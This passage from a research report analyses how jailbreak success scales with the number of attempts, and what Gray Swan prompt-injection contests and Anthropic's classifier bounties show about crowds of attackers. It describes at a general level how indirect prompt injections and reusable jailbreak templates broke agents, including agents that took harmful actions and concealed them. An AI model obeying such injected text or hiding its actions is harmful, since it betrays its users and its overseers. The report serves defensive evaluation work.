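The power law that Hughes and colleagues found for random garbling fitted their results up to 10,000 attempts per behaviour, and SABER uses results from 100 attempts to forecast success at 1,000. Users of a popular chatbot can make far more attempts than that. With more attempts, the share of unbroken behaviours might keep shrinking as the power law predicts, shrink much faster, or stop shrinking. Two papers from 2026 argue that success can rise faster than a fixed power law predicts. They give different explanations, and which one is right affects what a developer can infer from a small test.

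### Added text and exponential growth

In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) compared plain harmful requests with requests that included extra text designed to weaken the target's refusals. They call this prompt injection, but the text is part of the user's own prompt, so it is a jailbreak as defined earlier. They generated the text with two existing attack programs, GCG and AutoDAN. GCG searches for a string of near-gibberish, and AutoDAN uses a genetic search. They sampled many answers to each prompt from Llama and OLMo models and used another language model to judge them.

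With plain requests, the unbroken share fell slowly, as a power law. With the added text, it could fall exponentially:

plain requests: 1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν)

with added text: 1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

Here C, ν and μ are constants for a given target, attack and list. If μ is 0.001, the extra factor is 0.90 at 100 attempts, which a tester who stopped there would hardly notice, but it falls to 0.37 at 1,000 and 0.00005 at 10,000.

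The formulas extend the earlier derivation of the power law. If P is the chance that one answer to a given prompt is safe, the unbroken share is the average of P^N over prompts. Halder and colleagues assume that P has a maximum of e^(−μ), and that the share of prompts within a small fraction ε of this maximum is proportional to ε^ν. If P = e^(−μ) × (1 − ε), then P^N = e^(−μN) × (1 − ε)^N, and averaging the second factor over prompts gives the power law.

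If μ is zero, some prompts are almost perfectly safe, so the share of prompts still unbroken falls slowly. If μ is above zero, even the safest prompt has about a μ chance of producing an unsafe answer on each attempt, so that share must fall at least exponentially.

Added text did not have this effect on every target. Under attack, the curve bent well away from a power law on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, but stayed close to one on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Halder and colleagues conclude that the curve's shape depends on the strength of the attack relative to the target's safety training. According to *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, the main trends held for models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and for both attack programs.

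The paper also offers a toy model, borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets, of how this could happen. A prompt sets random weights on possible answers, the most likely answers form clusters, and some of the largest clusters count as unsafe. Text added to the prompt shifts the weights toward the unsafe clusters. A short string shifts them only slightly, so some prompts stay almost perfectly safe, but a long string shifts them enough that none do. This proves that the assumption can hold in such a system, but real language models may not resemble it.

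### Altered prompts and repeated answers

Marco Biroli's *Escaping Alignment* has a different explanation, based on models of glass in which a particle sits in a trap until random thermal motion carries it over the rim. In Biroli's version the trap is the target's refusal, and an attempt succeeds with probability

p = e^(−α − η/T)

The barrier α depends only on the behaviour. The barrier η depends on how the attacker altered the prompt, and takes a new random value with each alteration. T is the target's temperature. With α = 2 and T = 1, an alteration succeeds 0.7% of the time if η = 3 and 8% of the time if η = 0.5.

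An attacker can repeat an attack by making N altered prompts or by drawing M answers to each. Both use up attempts, but they aren't equivalent. Suppose an attacker has 100 attempts, and one altered prompt in ten has a 50% chance of success per answer while the other nine have none.

| Altered prompts (N) | Answers to each (M) | Chance that the behaviour stays unbroken |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.6% |
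| 10 | 10 | 35% |
| 1 | 100 | 90% |

Biroli proves that, for the same total number of attempts, new alterations do at least as well on average as repeated answers. The two do nearly equally well when M is well below e^α. On one small model, e^α was about 6 with a lenient judge and 110 with a strict one.

Whether a real attack succeeds depends partly on the choice of prompt and partly on randomness in the model's sampling. When Hughes and colleagues took garbled text prompts that had already worked once and sent them again, the prompts worked only 30% of the time on average. At temperature zero, a prompt tended either to keep working or to keep failing.

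### An exponent that drifts

To test the trap model, Biroli attacked two open Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 400 harmful requests from the public list AdvBench. Most of the alterations were random noise added to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which requires access to the model's internals. A smaller experiment with garbled text also supported the form of the trap model, but with different fitted values.

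Biroli made 100 alterations per behaviour, sampled 300 answers to each, and fitted five numbers: the average and spread of each barrier's parameter across behaviours, and the correlation between the two parameters. Biroli then tested the forecasts against a separate run of 10,000 alterations with one answer each.

The exponent that Biroli measured kept rising with N, whereas a fixed power law has the same exponent at every N. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model with the stricter of two automated judges. The last column gives the share of unbroken behaviours that would survive a tenfold increase in attempts if the exponent stopped rising at that point.

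| Altered prompts | Measured exponent | Exponent forecast from the first 100 | Survivors of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 74% |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 58% |
| 300 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 30% |
| 3,000 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 22% |

Biroli's forecasts of the share still unbroken after more than 100 alterations were typically off by a factor of 1.04 to 1.23 across both models and three ways of judging the answers. SABER's Beta distribution, fitted to the same data, was off by a factor of 1.25 to 1.94, and a fixed power law was off by a factor of up to 20.

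The exponent drifts because some behaviours are harder to elicit than others. After N attempts, the behaviours not yet elicited are mostly those whose chance per attempt is below about 1/N. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of that chance follows a bell curve. Suppose the median chance is 1 in 1,000 and one standard deviation is a factor of ten. Then 50% of behaviours have a chance below 1 in 1,000, 16% below 1 in 10,000, 2.3% below 1 in 100,000 and 0.13% below 1 in a million. Each tenfold step cuts the share by a larger factor than the one before (3, then 7, then 17), whereas under a power law the factor would stay the same. This may also be why nine of SABER's twelve forecasts were too low.

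A wide spread of difficulty makes a target weaker in a short test and stronger in a long one. With the strict judge, the typical behaviour had a 0.23% chance per attempt on the larger Qwen model and 0.15% on the smaller one. Yet 25 of the 400 behaviours never broke on the larger model in 10,000 attempts, compared with 5 on the smaller. (Biroli tuned the noise separately for each model, so this doesn't show which is safer in general.)

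### How a short list imitates exponential growth

Biroli argues that the exponential growth in Halder and colleagues' results may come from the length of the list. A real test covers a limited number of behaviours, n, with chances p₁ to pₙ, so the average failure rate is a sum of n exponential terms:

1 − ASR@N = (1/n) × [(1 − p₁)^N + (1 − p₂)^N + … + (1 − pₙ)^N]

The term with the smallest chance, p_min, shrinks most slowly. A behaviour that is twice as easy contributes only about e^(−p_min × N) times as much as the hardest one. That is 37% when N equals 1/p_min, and 0.7% when N is five times larger. Soon after N passes 1/p_min, the hardest behaviour therefore accounts for nearly the whole sum, and the average falls exponentially as that one behaviour does:

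1 − ASR@N ≈ (1/n) × (1 − p_min)^N

The table compares a list of 70 behaviours with the earlier example of an endless list, on which each group of behaviours is half as large as the one before and a tenth as likely to break. On the list of 70, 40 behaviours have a 1 in 10 chance of breaking per attempt, 20 have a 1 in 100 chance and 10 have a 1 in 1,000 chance, so the smallest p is 0.001.

| Attempts per behaviour | Unbroken on the endless list | Unbroken on the list of 70 |
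|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 60% |
| 100 | 33% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 11% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 0.0006% |

The target and attacker could be the same in both columns, but only the second list has run out of hard behaviours. At 10,000 attempts, there is only about a 1 in 2,000 chance that even one behaviour on that list remains unbroken, so its 0.0006% no longer describes a share of the list. The figure also doesn't measure how harder behaviours that the list's makers left out would hold up. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the same kind of explanation for Llama 3 8B, on which every behaviour broke.

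The change also shows in the exponent. For a single behaviour, the exponent is N × p, so it grows in proportion to N, much faster than the slow drift Biroli measured. On the smaller Qwen model, with the lenient judge, the hardest behaviour had about a 1 in 111 chance of success per attempt. The curve followed Biroli's forecast up to about 111 attempts and then departed from it, with the exponent rising from about 2 to about 100. When Biroli drew shorter lists at random from the 400 behaviours, their curves departed earlier. With the strict judge, the departure was forecast at about 20,000 attempts, beyond the end of the run.

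But the early break came largely from the judge's errors. A person checked 97 answers on the 20 hardest behaviours that only the lenient judge had flagged, and found that just 2 were harmful. Regular errors like these are enough to produce an exponential curve, even on behaviours that the attack never breaks. The same thing could have happened in Halder and colleagues' experiments if the added text led to confused answers that their judge misread.

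The slower drift doesn't have this problem. On the larger Qwen model, no single behaviour accounted for more than half of the unbroken share until after 5,000 attempts, and the exponent rose with both judges.

A finite list could also explain why exponential growth appeared only with the added text. If the text raises the smallest chance of success on the list from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a run of several thousand attempts will show exponential growth with the text and a power law without it. GPT-4.5 might have stayed on a power law because its hardest behaviours were still very unlikely to be elicited. None of this refutes Halder and colleagues. Biroli's model does not cover attacks such as GCG and AutoDAN, which search for effective text, and such text may actually give every behaviour a minimum chance of success.

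### What would make the curve level off

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran plotted the success of four kinds of attack against computing power and fitted a curve that rises quickly and then flattens. A good fit doesn't prove that there is a ceiling, because a power law also looks almost flat late in a test. On the endless list, for example, 9,000 extra attempts per behaviour reduce the share of behaviours still unbroken only from 16% to 8%. A real ceiling would need a cause, and there are at least three possible causes.

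One reason success can level off is that some behaviours are impossible for the attacker to elicit. If attacks have no chance of succeeding on a share z of the behaviours, the success rate can never exceed 1 − z. The table gives the number of behaviours, out of 400, for which no attack succeeded in Biroli's run of 10,000 attempts.

| Judge | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0 | 4 |
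| Strict | 5 | 25 |
| Both must agree | 39 | 43 |

These behaviours may be impossible or just very hard to produce. If each attempt had a 0.03% chance of success, or about 1 in 3,300, all of 10,000 attempts would still fail 5% of the time. Biroli treats the behaviours as having a small, unknown chance of occurring. Based on an experiment in which they sent plain requests 100 times, Nguyen and colleagues similarly suggest that safety training makes unsafe answers unlikely but not impossible.

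However, an attack's chance of success can be exactly zero. Nguyen's team, like many developers, limited the target model to the 40 most likely word fragments at each step, so it could never produce an answer that required a less likely one. A filter that always blocks a certain prompt also reduces the chance to zero until the attacker rewords the prompt.

The curve will also flatten if later attempts are too similar to earlier ones. In the example with 100 attempts, an attacker who keeps using one altered prompt has a 90% chance of having picked a useless one, and a million more answers to that prompt would not change that. A more extreme case occurred when Zhang and colleagues accidentally repeated one attempt 100 times. A tester who sees the curve flatten for this reason might mistake the limits of the attack program for the strength of the target.

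Finally, a defender can react. Suppose each failed attempt carries a probability d that the developer bans the account. The chance of success before a ban is

p / [p + (1 − p) × d]

If p is 0.1% and d is 1%, this comes to 9%, however many attempts the attacker had planned. Ten accounts would raise it to 61% if bans on them are independent. Patches can have a similar effect. If the developer halves p after every 1,000 attempts, a behaviour that starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt has only an 18% chance of ever being elicited. Biroli's experiments used only open models, so they could not include bans or patches.

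### Telling the explanations apart

Testing more behaviours would distinguish between the explanations better than making more attempts on the same ones. A tester could run the same attack on lists of 400 and 4,000 behaviours drawn from the same source and compare where exponential growth begins.

| Explanation | Where exponential growth begins on the longer list |
|---|---|
| Every behaviour has a minimum chance μ (Halder and colleagues) | About the same place, near 1/μ attempts |
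| Bell curve of log chances, with the spread fitted to Qwen2.5 7B (Biroli) | At about 3 times as many attempts |
| Beta distribution with α = 0.4 (SABER) | At about 300 times as many attempts |

The last two rows follow from how much harder the hardest of 4,000 behaviours should be than the hardest of 400. Under the Beta distribution, the share of behaviours with a success chance below p is proportional to p^α when p is near zero. With α = 0.4, making the list ten times longer lowers the smallest success chance by a factor of about 10^(1/0.4), or 316.

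Biroli's shorter lists tested this on a small scale, but the decisive test would use text from GCG or AutoDAN. People would have to check the flagged answers for the hardest behaviours, because a judge that misclassifies a constant share of answers would also leave the break in the same place. To look for a ceiling, the tester should take the behaviours the attack failed to elicit, make many more attempts on them with fresh prompts, and then try a different attack.

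Until someone does this, a test with 100 attempts supports very different forecasts. For example, the exponent at 100 attempts might be 0.24, as on the larger Qwen model.

| Assumption about further attempts | Share of the survivors still unbroken after 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| Half of the survivors are impossible for this attacker | At least 50% |
| The exponent stays at 0.24 | 44% |
| The exponent rises as it did on Qwen2.5 7B | 22% |
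| Power law with ν = 0.14, plus exponential decline with μ = 0.001 | 3% |

If either Biroli or Halder and colleagues are right, a developer who assumes a fixed exponent would underestimate a persistent attacker, predicting an unbroken share 2 or 13 times too large. If there is a ceiling, the developer would overestimate this attacker but could still be wrong about the next one, who may find the surviving behaviours easy to break.

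## Whether more human attackers find new failures

If the second view is right about how much attackers differ, newcomers to a large contest should keep breaking behaviours that earlier entrants could not. Gray Swan has run two contests large enough to provide evidence on this, and Anthropic has paid hundreds of people to attack its filters. But most of the published totals count successful attacks, which can number in the thousands without revealing any new failures.

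### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

In late 2025, Dziemian and colleagues ran a contest called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. It lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. In each scenario, the attacker could fill one slot in an email, file or web page that the agent would read. The attacker saw the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which harmful action the agent had to take, which is more than a real attacker would usually know. The organisers asked companies to switch off any extra filters, so the results are for the models alone.

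Most of the 41 scenarios used both judges, the program that looked for the harmful action and the model that scored the agent's final message on points such as concealment. The model scored from 0 to 10, with a pass mark of 7. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the model.

The second judge lowered the success rates substantially. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest target, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and 53% of those passed the second judge, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest target, only 24% passed, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Counting every harmful action, whether or not the agent admitted to it, would roughly double the rate for Gemini and quadruple the rate for Opus.

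About 60 attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded (0.5%), and they broke 13 of the 37 scored behaviours (35%). Even with so few successes, more than three quarters repeated a behaviour that somebody had already broken. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 1,670 attempts succeeded and all 37 behaviours broke, so 98% of the successes were repeats.

### A straight line and a narrow range

Dziemian and colleagues plotted each model's total successes against the number of attempts and got nearly straight lines. The lines support their conclusion that even the more robust models remain susceptible under sustained pressure, but they don't show that attackers kept finding new failures. With 13 models and 37 behaviours, there were fewer than 500 possible pairs of model and behaviour, so more than nine in ten of the 8,648 successes must have repeated a behaviour already elicited from the same model.

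The total number of successful attacks can rise in a straight line after a single discovery. Suppose one person finds a template that works 5% of the time, and contestants then keep reusing it with small changes. The total rises by about 50 for every thousand attempts for as long as they continue, although nobody has learned anything since the first success. The organisers removed only exact copies aimed at the same model and behaviour, so contestants could change one word and have the attack counted again.

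The lines for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models steepen between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attackers had found effective strategies and were reusing them. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) warns security teams that a larger set of attacks may just repeat the same attack. Zorz also reports that training on more prompt injections left agents easier to hijack.

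The contest allows a more direct comparison, between models that attracted more attackers and models that attracted fewer. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear correlation between the attack success rate against a model and the number of people who attacked it. They take this as a sign that success rates differ because the models differ, which is probably right. But the result is weak evidence about whether the number of attackers matters, because most models had between 130 and 160. Even if the success rate rose in proportion to the number of attackers, going from 130 to 160 would raise it by only 23%, which would be hard to detect among models whose rates varied by a factor of 17.

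Success per attempt is also the wrong measure of whether more attackers find new failures. An eleventh attacker who succeeds as often as the first ten leaves the average success rate unchanged, even if that person breaks three behaviours that the others could not. The effect would appear in the total number of behaviours broken.

### Fifty people and four templates

A small share of the contest's 464 entrants did most of the attacking. The top 50 made about 88% of the attempts and had about 88% of the successes. They averaged about 4,800 attempts each, compared with 79 for the other entrants.

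The 50 people who made the most attempts can't have had more than 88% of the successes, so their success rate per attempt was no higher than average. They may have chosen harder targets or experimented more. Still, the concentration of successes seems to result from persistence at least as much as skill, and it does not by itself support the view that a few strong attackers matter most.

The attacks that worked in many scenarios also support that view. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of near-identical successful attacks that each covered at least three scenarios.

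| Group | Scenarios broken | Models broken | Attacks in the group | People who wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 9 | 63 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 9 | 19 | 9 |

One person's template, with minor changes, broke about half of the 41 scenarios. A contest without that person might have missed the template, and a hundred more entrants using ordinary methods might not have made up for the loss. Nine people arrived at the fifth template, either independently or by imitation, and eight of them added nothing new by doing so.

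The five groups contain only 117 attacks, a small share of the total. Most successful attacks did not belong to a template that worked widely. These may include many separate discoveries, but also many near-copies within a single scenario, since the search for broad templates left such copies out.

### Which attacks transfer

Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks that succeed against one model also work against others. They took up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and behaviour, 2,679 in all, and ran them against all 13 models and two more.

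The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0% on Opus 4.5. Attacks that had broken GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 succeeded more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus 4.5, where they succeeded 1% to 5% of the time.

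Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit deeper weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Part of the pattern could arise more simply, because attackers broke only 13 of the scored behaviours on Opus 4.5, presumably the easiest ones, and easy behaviours should break on other models too. The 276 attacks from Qwen3 VL cover at least 31 behaviours, including many that no one broke on Opus 4.5.

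This can't be the whole explanation. If the Qwen attacks were spread fairly evenly across behaviours, roughly a hundred of them targeted behaviours that other attacks did elicit from Opus 4.5, and almost none of those hundred worked. The organisers could compare transfer rates for each behaviour to find out how much transfer depends on the attack and how much on the behaviour.

The developer of a robust model should not count every contestant as a tester of that model. Someone who made a thousand attempts on Qwen3 VL and often succeeded has shown very little about Opus 4.5. Results from a few people who can break the strongest model are more useful, because those people have probably found attacks that also work on most of the others.

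The transfer rates are a little uncertain because the team ran each attack once per model. Attacks often failed when the team resent them to the model they had broken, although those that had broken the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time.

### Five people who broke everything

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan contest with more participants. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models between 8 March and 6 April 2025. The contest had 44 scenarios and $171,800 in prizes. Contestants could use direct prompt injections and, in some scenarios, indirect ones. Automated judges gave the first verdict, and experts from the UK AI Security Institute reviewed appeals.

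More than 62,000 attempts, about 3.4%, succeeded. The rate ranged from 1.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode to 6.5% for Llama 3.3 70B (Gray Swan, 2025). Yet contestants found at least one successful attack for every behaviour on every model.

In a contest later in the year, attackers succeeded on 35% of behaviours against Claude Opus 4.5. Models may well have become much harder to break by then, but the lower rate could also reflect differences between the contests. The most robust model in the spring contest received about 2,500 attempts per behaviour, nearly eight times as many as Opus 4.5, and the later contest also required the agent to hide what it had done.

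The Gray Swan leaderboard is the best evidence from either contest on how much a crowd adds beyond what its strongest members find. Gray Swan ranked people by "unique breaks", and the top five all finished with 924. That is 44 times 21, so each of them apparently broke all 44 behaviours on 21 of the 22 models. Two models joined late, which probably explains the missing one. The person in tenth place had 835 breaks, or 90% of the top score.

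By this measure, any one of the five found everything on those 21 models, and the other 2,000 or so people added nothing. This result strongly supports the third view, that strength matters more than numbers, but there are reasons to be careful with it.

The test had become too easy to tell attackers apart. When five people reach the maximum score, a sixth person with a new method can't raise it. A harder list might have shown that the five had different strengths. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, the best participant among those who tried every scenario succeeded in 75% of them, while all the participants together succeeded in every one.

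The five may also have learned from other Gray Swan contestants, who belong to the same online community. A template that one person mentions there can appear in many people's results, so the five's scores don't measure what each could have done alone.

A large pool also helps find strong attackers. Nobody knew beforehand who the five would be, and a developer who recruited 100 of the 2,000 contestants at random would have had about a 23% chance of including at least one of the five. With ten recruits, the chance would have been 2.5%.

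Zou and colleagues also measured how useful the crowd's attacks would be to a later attacker. They selected 4,700 successful attacks, up to five for each pair of model and behaviour, and tried them on 19 models.

| Attacks tried per behaviour | Share of behaviours broken |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% to 60%, depending on the model |
| 10 | Close to 100% for most models |
| 100 | Nearly all, for most models |

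Two of the 19 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not taken part in the contest. Attacks from the collection succeeded far more often than attempts in the contest, which took about 29 tries per success, because every attack in the collection had already worked at least once. A new attacker who has the collection therefore has a large advantage over one who has to invent attacks.

The attacks also transferred between models much as attacks did in the later contest. Those that had broken robust models worked on many others, and models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. One template that the team tested in a single message succeeded on 58% of behaviours for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 33% for Llama 3.3 70B.

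### From 183 attackers to 339

In both Gray Swan contests, attackers succeeded many thousands of times. Anthropic set a much harder goal in tests of its Constitutional Classifier filters. Attackers had to find a universal jailbreak, which here meant one method that gets detailed answers to a whole list of questions about dangerous weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first test. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, professional red-teamers and motivated beginners. About 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. They worked an estimated total of 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417) over about two months, for rewards of up to $15,000 per report.

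None of the participants' 113 reports contained a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that got the model to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine reports succeeded on more than six questions. When the team required full detail, no report succeeded on more than five, and the best participant got answers to six by combining several reports.

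Together, the reports covered all ten questions at the half-detail standard, although no single report came close to doing so. Four reports met that standard on even the hardest question, and more than 30 met it on the easiest. A group of attackers who shared their methods could therefore have obtained partial answers to all ten. Whether the test counts as a success for the defence depends on whether the realistic threat is one person with one method or a group that shares what it knows.

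The quality of those answers is doubtful, because many of the best reports beat the scoring system rather than the filters. Some attackers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers likely to contain some of the details on the marking list.

The filters in this test were also impractically strict and would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. Anthropic then built a version that increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and in February 2025 it opened a demonstration of its classifiers to anyone who wanted to take part. Anthropic reported the results itself in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

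| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers counted | 183 of 405 invited | 339 of 13,960 users |
| Length | About two months | One week |
| Estimated hours, counted attackers | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | 10, on several kinds of weapon | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One retry, after learning which answers had passed | An automated grader that participants could use repeatedly |
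| Attackers who answered every question | None | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | 1, and 1 borderline |

The different results of the tests with 183 and 339 attackers don't show that the number of people mattered, because the filters, questions, feedback and rules also changed. Even if everything else had stayed the same, the results would be weak evidence that 183 attackers were too few and 339 were enough. If each attacker has a 1 in 339 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, there is a 58% chance that all 183 will fail.

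The sizes of the two crowds are hard to compare, too. For the demonstration, Anthropic counted only people who had answered at least one question, which leaves out more than 13,000 who tried but answered none. The definition of a participant in the bounty did not require any success. The larger group also spent less time per person, about 11 hours compared with 26.

The timing of the successes is more informative, because it suggests that the attackers were learning as they went. Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, and then four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days. If successes had been equally likely on every day, the chance of all four falling in the last two days would have been less than 1%. Anthropic had also announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, which may have drawn more effort. If the test had ended after five days, the same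 crowd attacking the same filters would have had no successes.

### Later bounties

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated system guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its ongoing *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Requiring novelty affects the count of successes, because contests that pay by the number of successes encourage people to reuse what works, while this bounty pays nothing for a repeat.

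*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the filters and counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that get the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Filter system | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
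|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | None |

The downward trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the production version had been as vulnerable as the previous generation, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The team also changed the test before the last two systems, replacing four of the eight questions, giving participants sample questions with marking guides and raising the rewards for attacks that worked on more questions.

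Dividing by the number of attempts is a sensible way to compare campaigns of different sizes, but it means assuming that the next hundred thousand attempts will be as productive as the last. It also leaves out the number of people, since either ten experts or a thousand beginners could produce 198,000 attempts.

That difference mattered for the system with two filters in sequence. The bounty's participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty found some, with considerable effort and automated tools. The participants might eventually have found one too with more attempts, but the result suggests that a group of attackers can exhaust the failures it is able to find while the target still has serious ones that other people can find.

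### The missing curve

None of these tests measures how many new failures each extra person finds. Measuring this requires a simple analysis that ecologists use to judge whether further sampling would turn up new species. An analyst lists the distinct failures each attacker found, puts the attackers in random order, and counts the distinct failures found by the first attacker, then by the first two together, and so on. The analyst repeats this with many random orders and averages the results.

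There is also an exact formula. Let M be the number of attackers, and let mᵢ be the number of them who found failure i. The expected number of distinct failures found by k attackers, drawn at random, is

S(k) = Σ [1 − C(M − mᵢ, k) / C(M, k)]

The sum runs over all the failures, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from M. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen people missed failure i.

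Suppose 100 attackers found 40 distinct failures. Ten common failures were each found by 50 attackers, ten uncommon ones were each found by five, and the remaining twenty were each found by only one.

| Attackers drawn | Common failures found | Uncommon failures found | Rare failures found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 16.2 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 29.7 |
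| 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |

Ten attackers are enough for the common failures. After fifty, nearly everything new is a failure that only one person in the whole pool can find, and the curve is still climbing when the pool runs out. The average gain from the hundredth attacker is the number of failures that exactly one person found, divided by the number of attackers. Here that is 20/100, or one new failure for every five people. If every failure had been common, the same 100 attackers would have produced a curve that was flat after the first ten or so. (How far such a curve can be extended to people who never took part is a question for the statistics of robustness estimates.)

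The random order is essential because a curve in chronological order would mix the effect of the number of attackers with other changes during the contest. In a real contest, organisers release scenarios in stages, strong attackers may arrive early, and everyone improves with practice.

Attackers who make more attempts will find more failures, so a second version of the curve should hold the number of attempts constant. An analyst could draw the same number of attempts from each person's record, then compare ten people who made 100 attempts each with one person who made 1,000. Any difference would show what separate people add beyond extra attempts. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, this sampling would exclude many occasional contestants, who made too few attempts to sample from.

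The hardest decision is what counts as a distinct failure. Counting behaviours caps the total at 37, while counting prompts may let it grow indefinitely, because people can always change a word. Methods are a better unit, but someone has to decide where one method ends and the next begins. Dziemian and colleagues had a language model describe the strategies behind the submissions, sorted more than 150,000 descriptions into nearly 1,000 clusters, and then reduced these to 27 strategies. A few dozen attackers might be enough to find all 27 strategies, but new clusters could still be appearing at the 464th attacker.

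Copying would flatten the curve as well. If contestants share a template, many of them will record the same failure, making it look as though each would have found it alone. An accurate estimate for attackers who work separately would need a contest in which they can't communicate.

Gray Swan has the records needed for a first study of whether more human attackers find new failures. It knows which participant made each attack, and it has given the full data from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena to government AI institutes in Britain and the United States.

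### A smaller pool of capable attackers

Any such curve would describe the people who took part and might not describe attackers in later years. In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform with its largest prize fund yet, $300,000 for indirect prompt injections, and released new scenarios each week until 2 November. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the platform's chat server has about 15,000 members. That is many more than the almost 2,000 people who took part in the spring 2025 contest or the 464 who took part in the one at the end of that year.

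Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to attack leading models has shrunk. In the first contest, in September 2024, the targets were chatbots, and clever contestants could usually break even the best of them within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent now takes much more technical skill. But Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience, and the new platform includes beginners' challenges and training certificates.

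If Fredrikson is right, 500 entrants in 2026 may include fewer people who can break a leading model than 500 entrants did in 2024. Some of the fall in success rates between contests could then come from a change in the attackers. Organisers could check this by having each new group of contestants also attack one old model, with its version and filters unchanged.

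## Whether groups of trained attacker models stay varied

If fewer people can break a leading model, developers will rely more on trained attacker models, which they can copy as often as they like. Whether these copies can replace a varied crowd of people depends on how training affects their variety. The 2022 attacker wrote nearly the same question every time, which is discouraging. Researchers have since tried training several attackers together and pushing them to differ, an approach partly drawn from robotics.

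### Several adversaries for one robot

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, trained simulated robots to move forward while an adversary disturbed their movements. Both learned by trial and error. The robot earned a reward for moving well, and the adversary earned the same amount with a minus sign. With n adversaries, the program picked one at random for each practice run, so the goal of training was

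max over θ, min over φ₁ … φₙ, of (1/n) × [R(θ, φ₁) + … + R(θ, φₙ)]

Here θ stands for the robot's control settings, φᵢ for those of adversary i, and R for the robot's expected total reward against that adversary.

Vinitsky and colleagues explain the benefit of several adversaries with a robot walking in the wind. The scores below are invented.

| Robot's strategy | Wind from the north | Wind from the south | Average |
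|---|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Lean south | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Walk carefully | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A robot trained against a single adversary that blows wind from the north learns to lean north. It scores 10 in training but falls over when a new adversary blows wind from the south. If it trains against both winds, its best strategy is to walk carefully.

To test this, the team trained several robots from different random starting points, then tested each one against the others' adversaries. Robots trained against one adversary did well against their own but very badly against those from other runs. Robots trained against three adversaries did about as well against those from other runs as against their own. Weaker adversaries could have produced the same pattern, but robots trained against a group also earned higher average rewards under friction they had not met in training.

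| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah (two legs) | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
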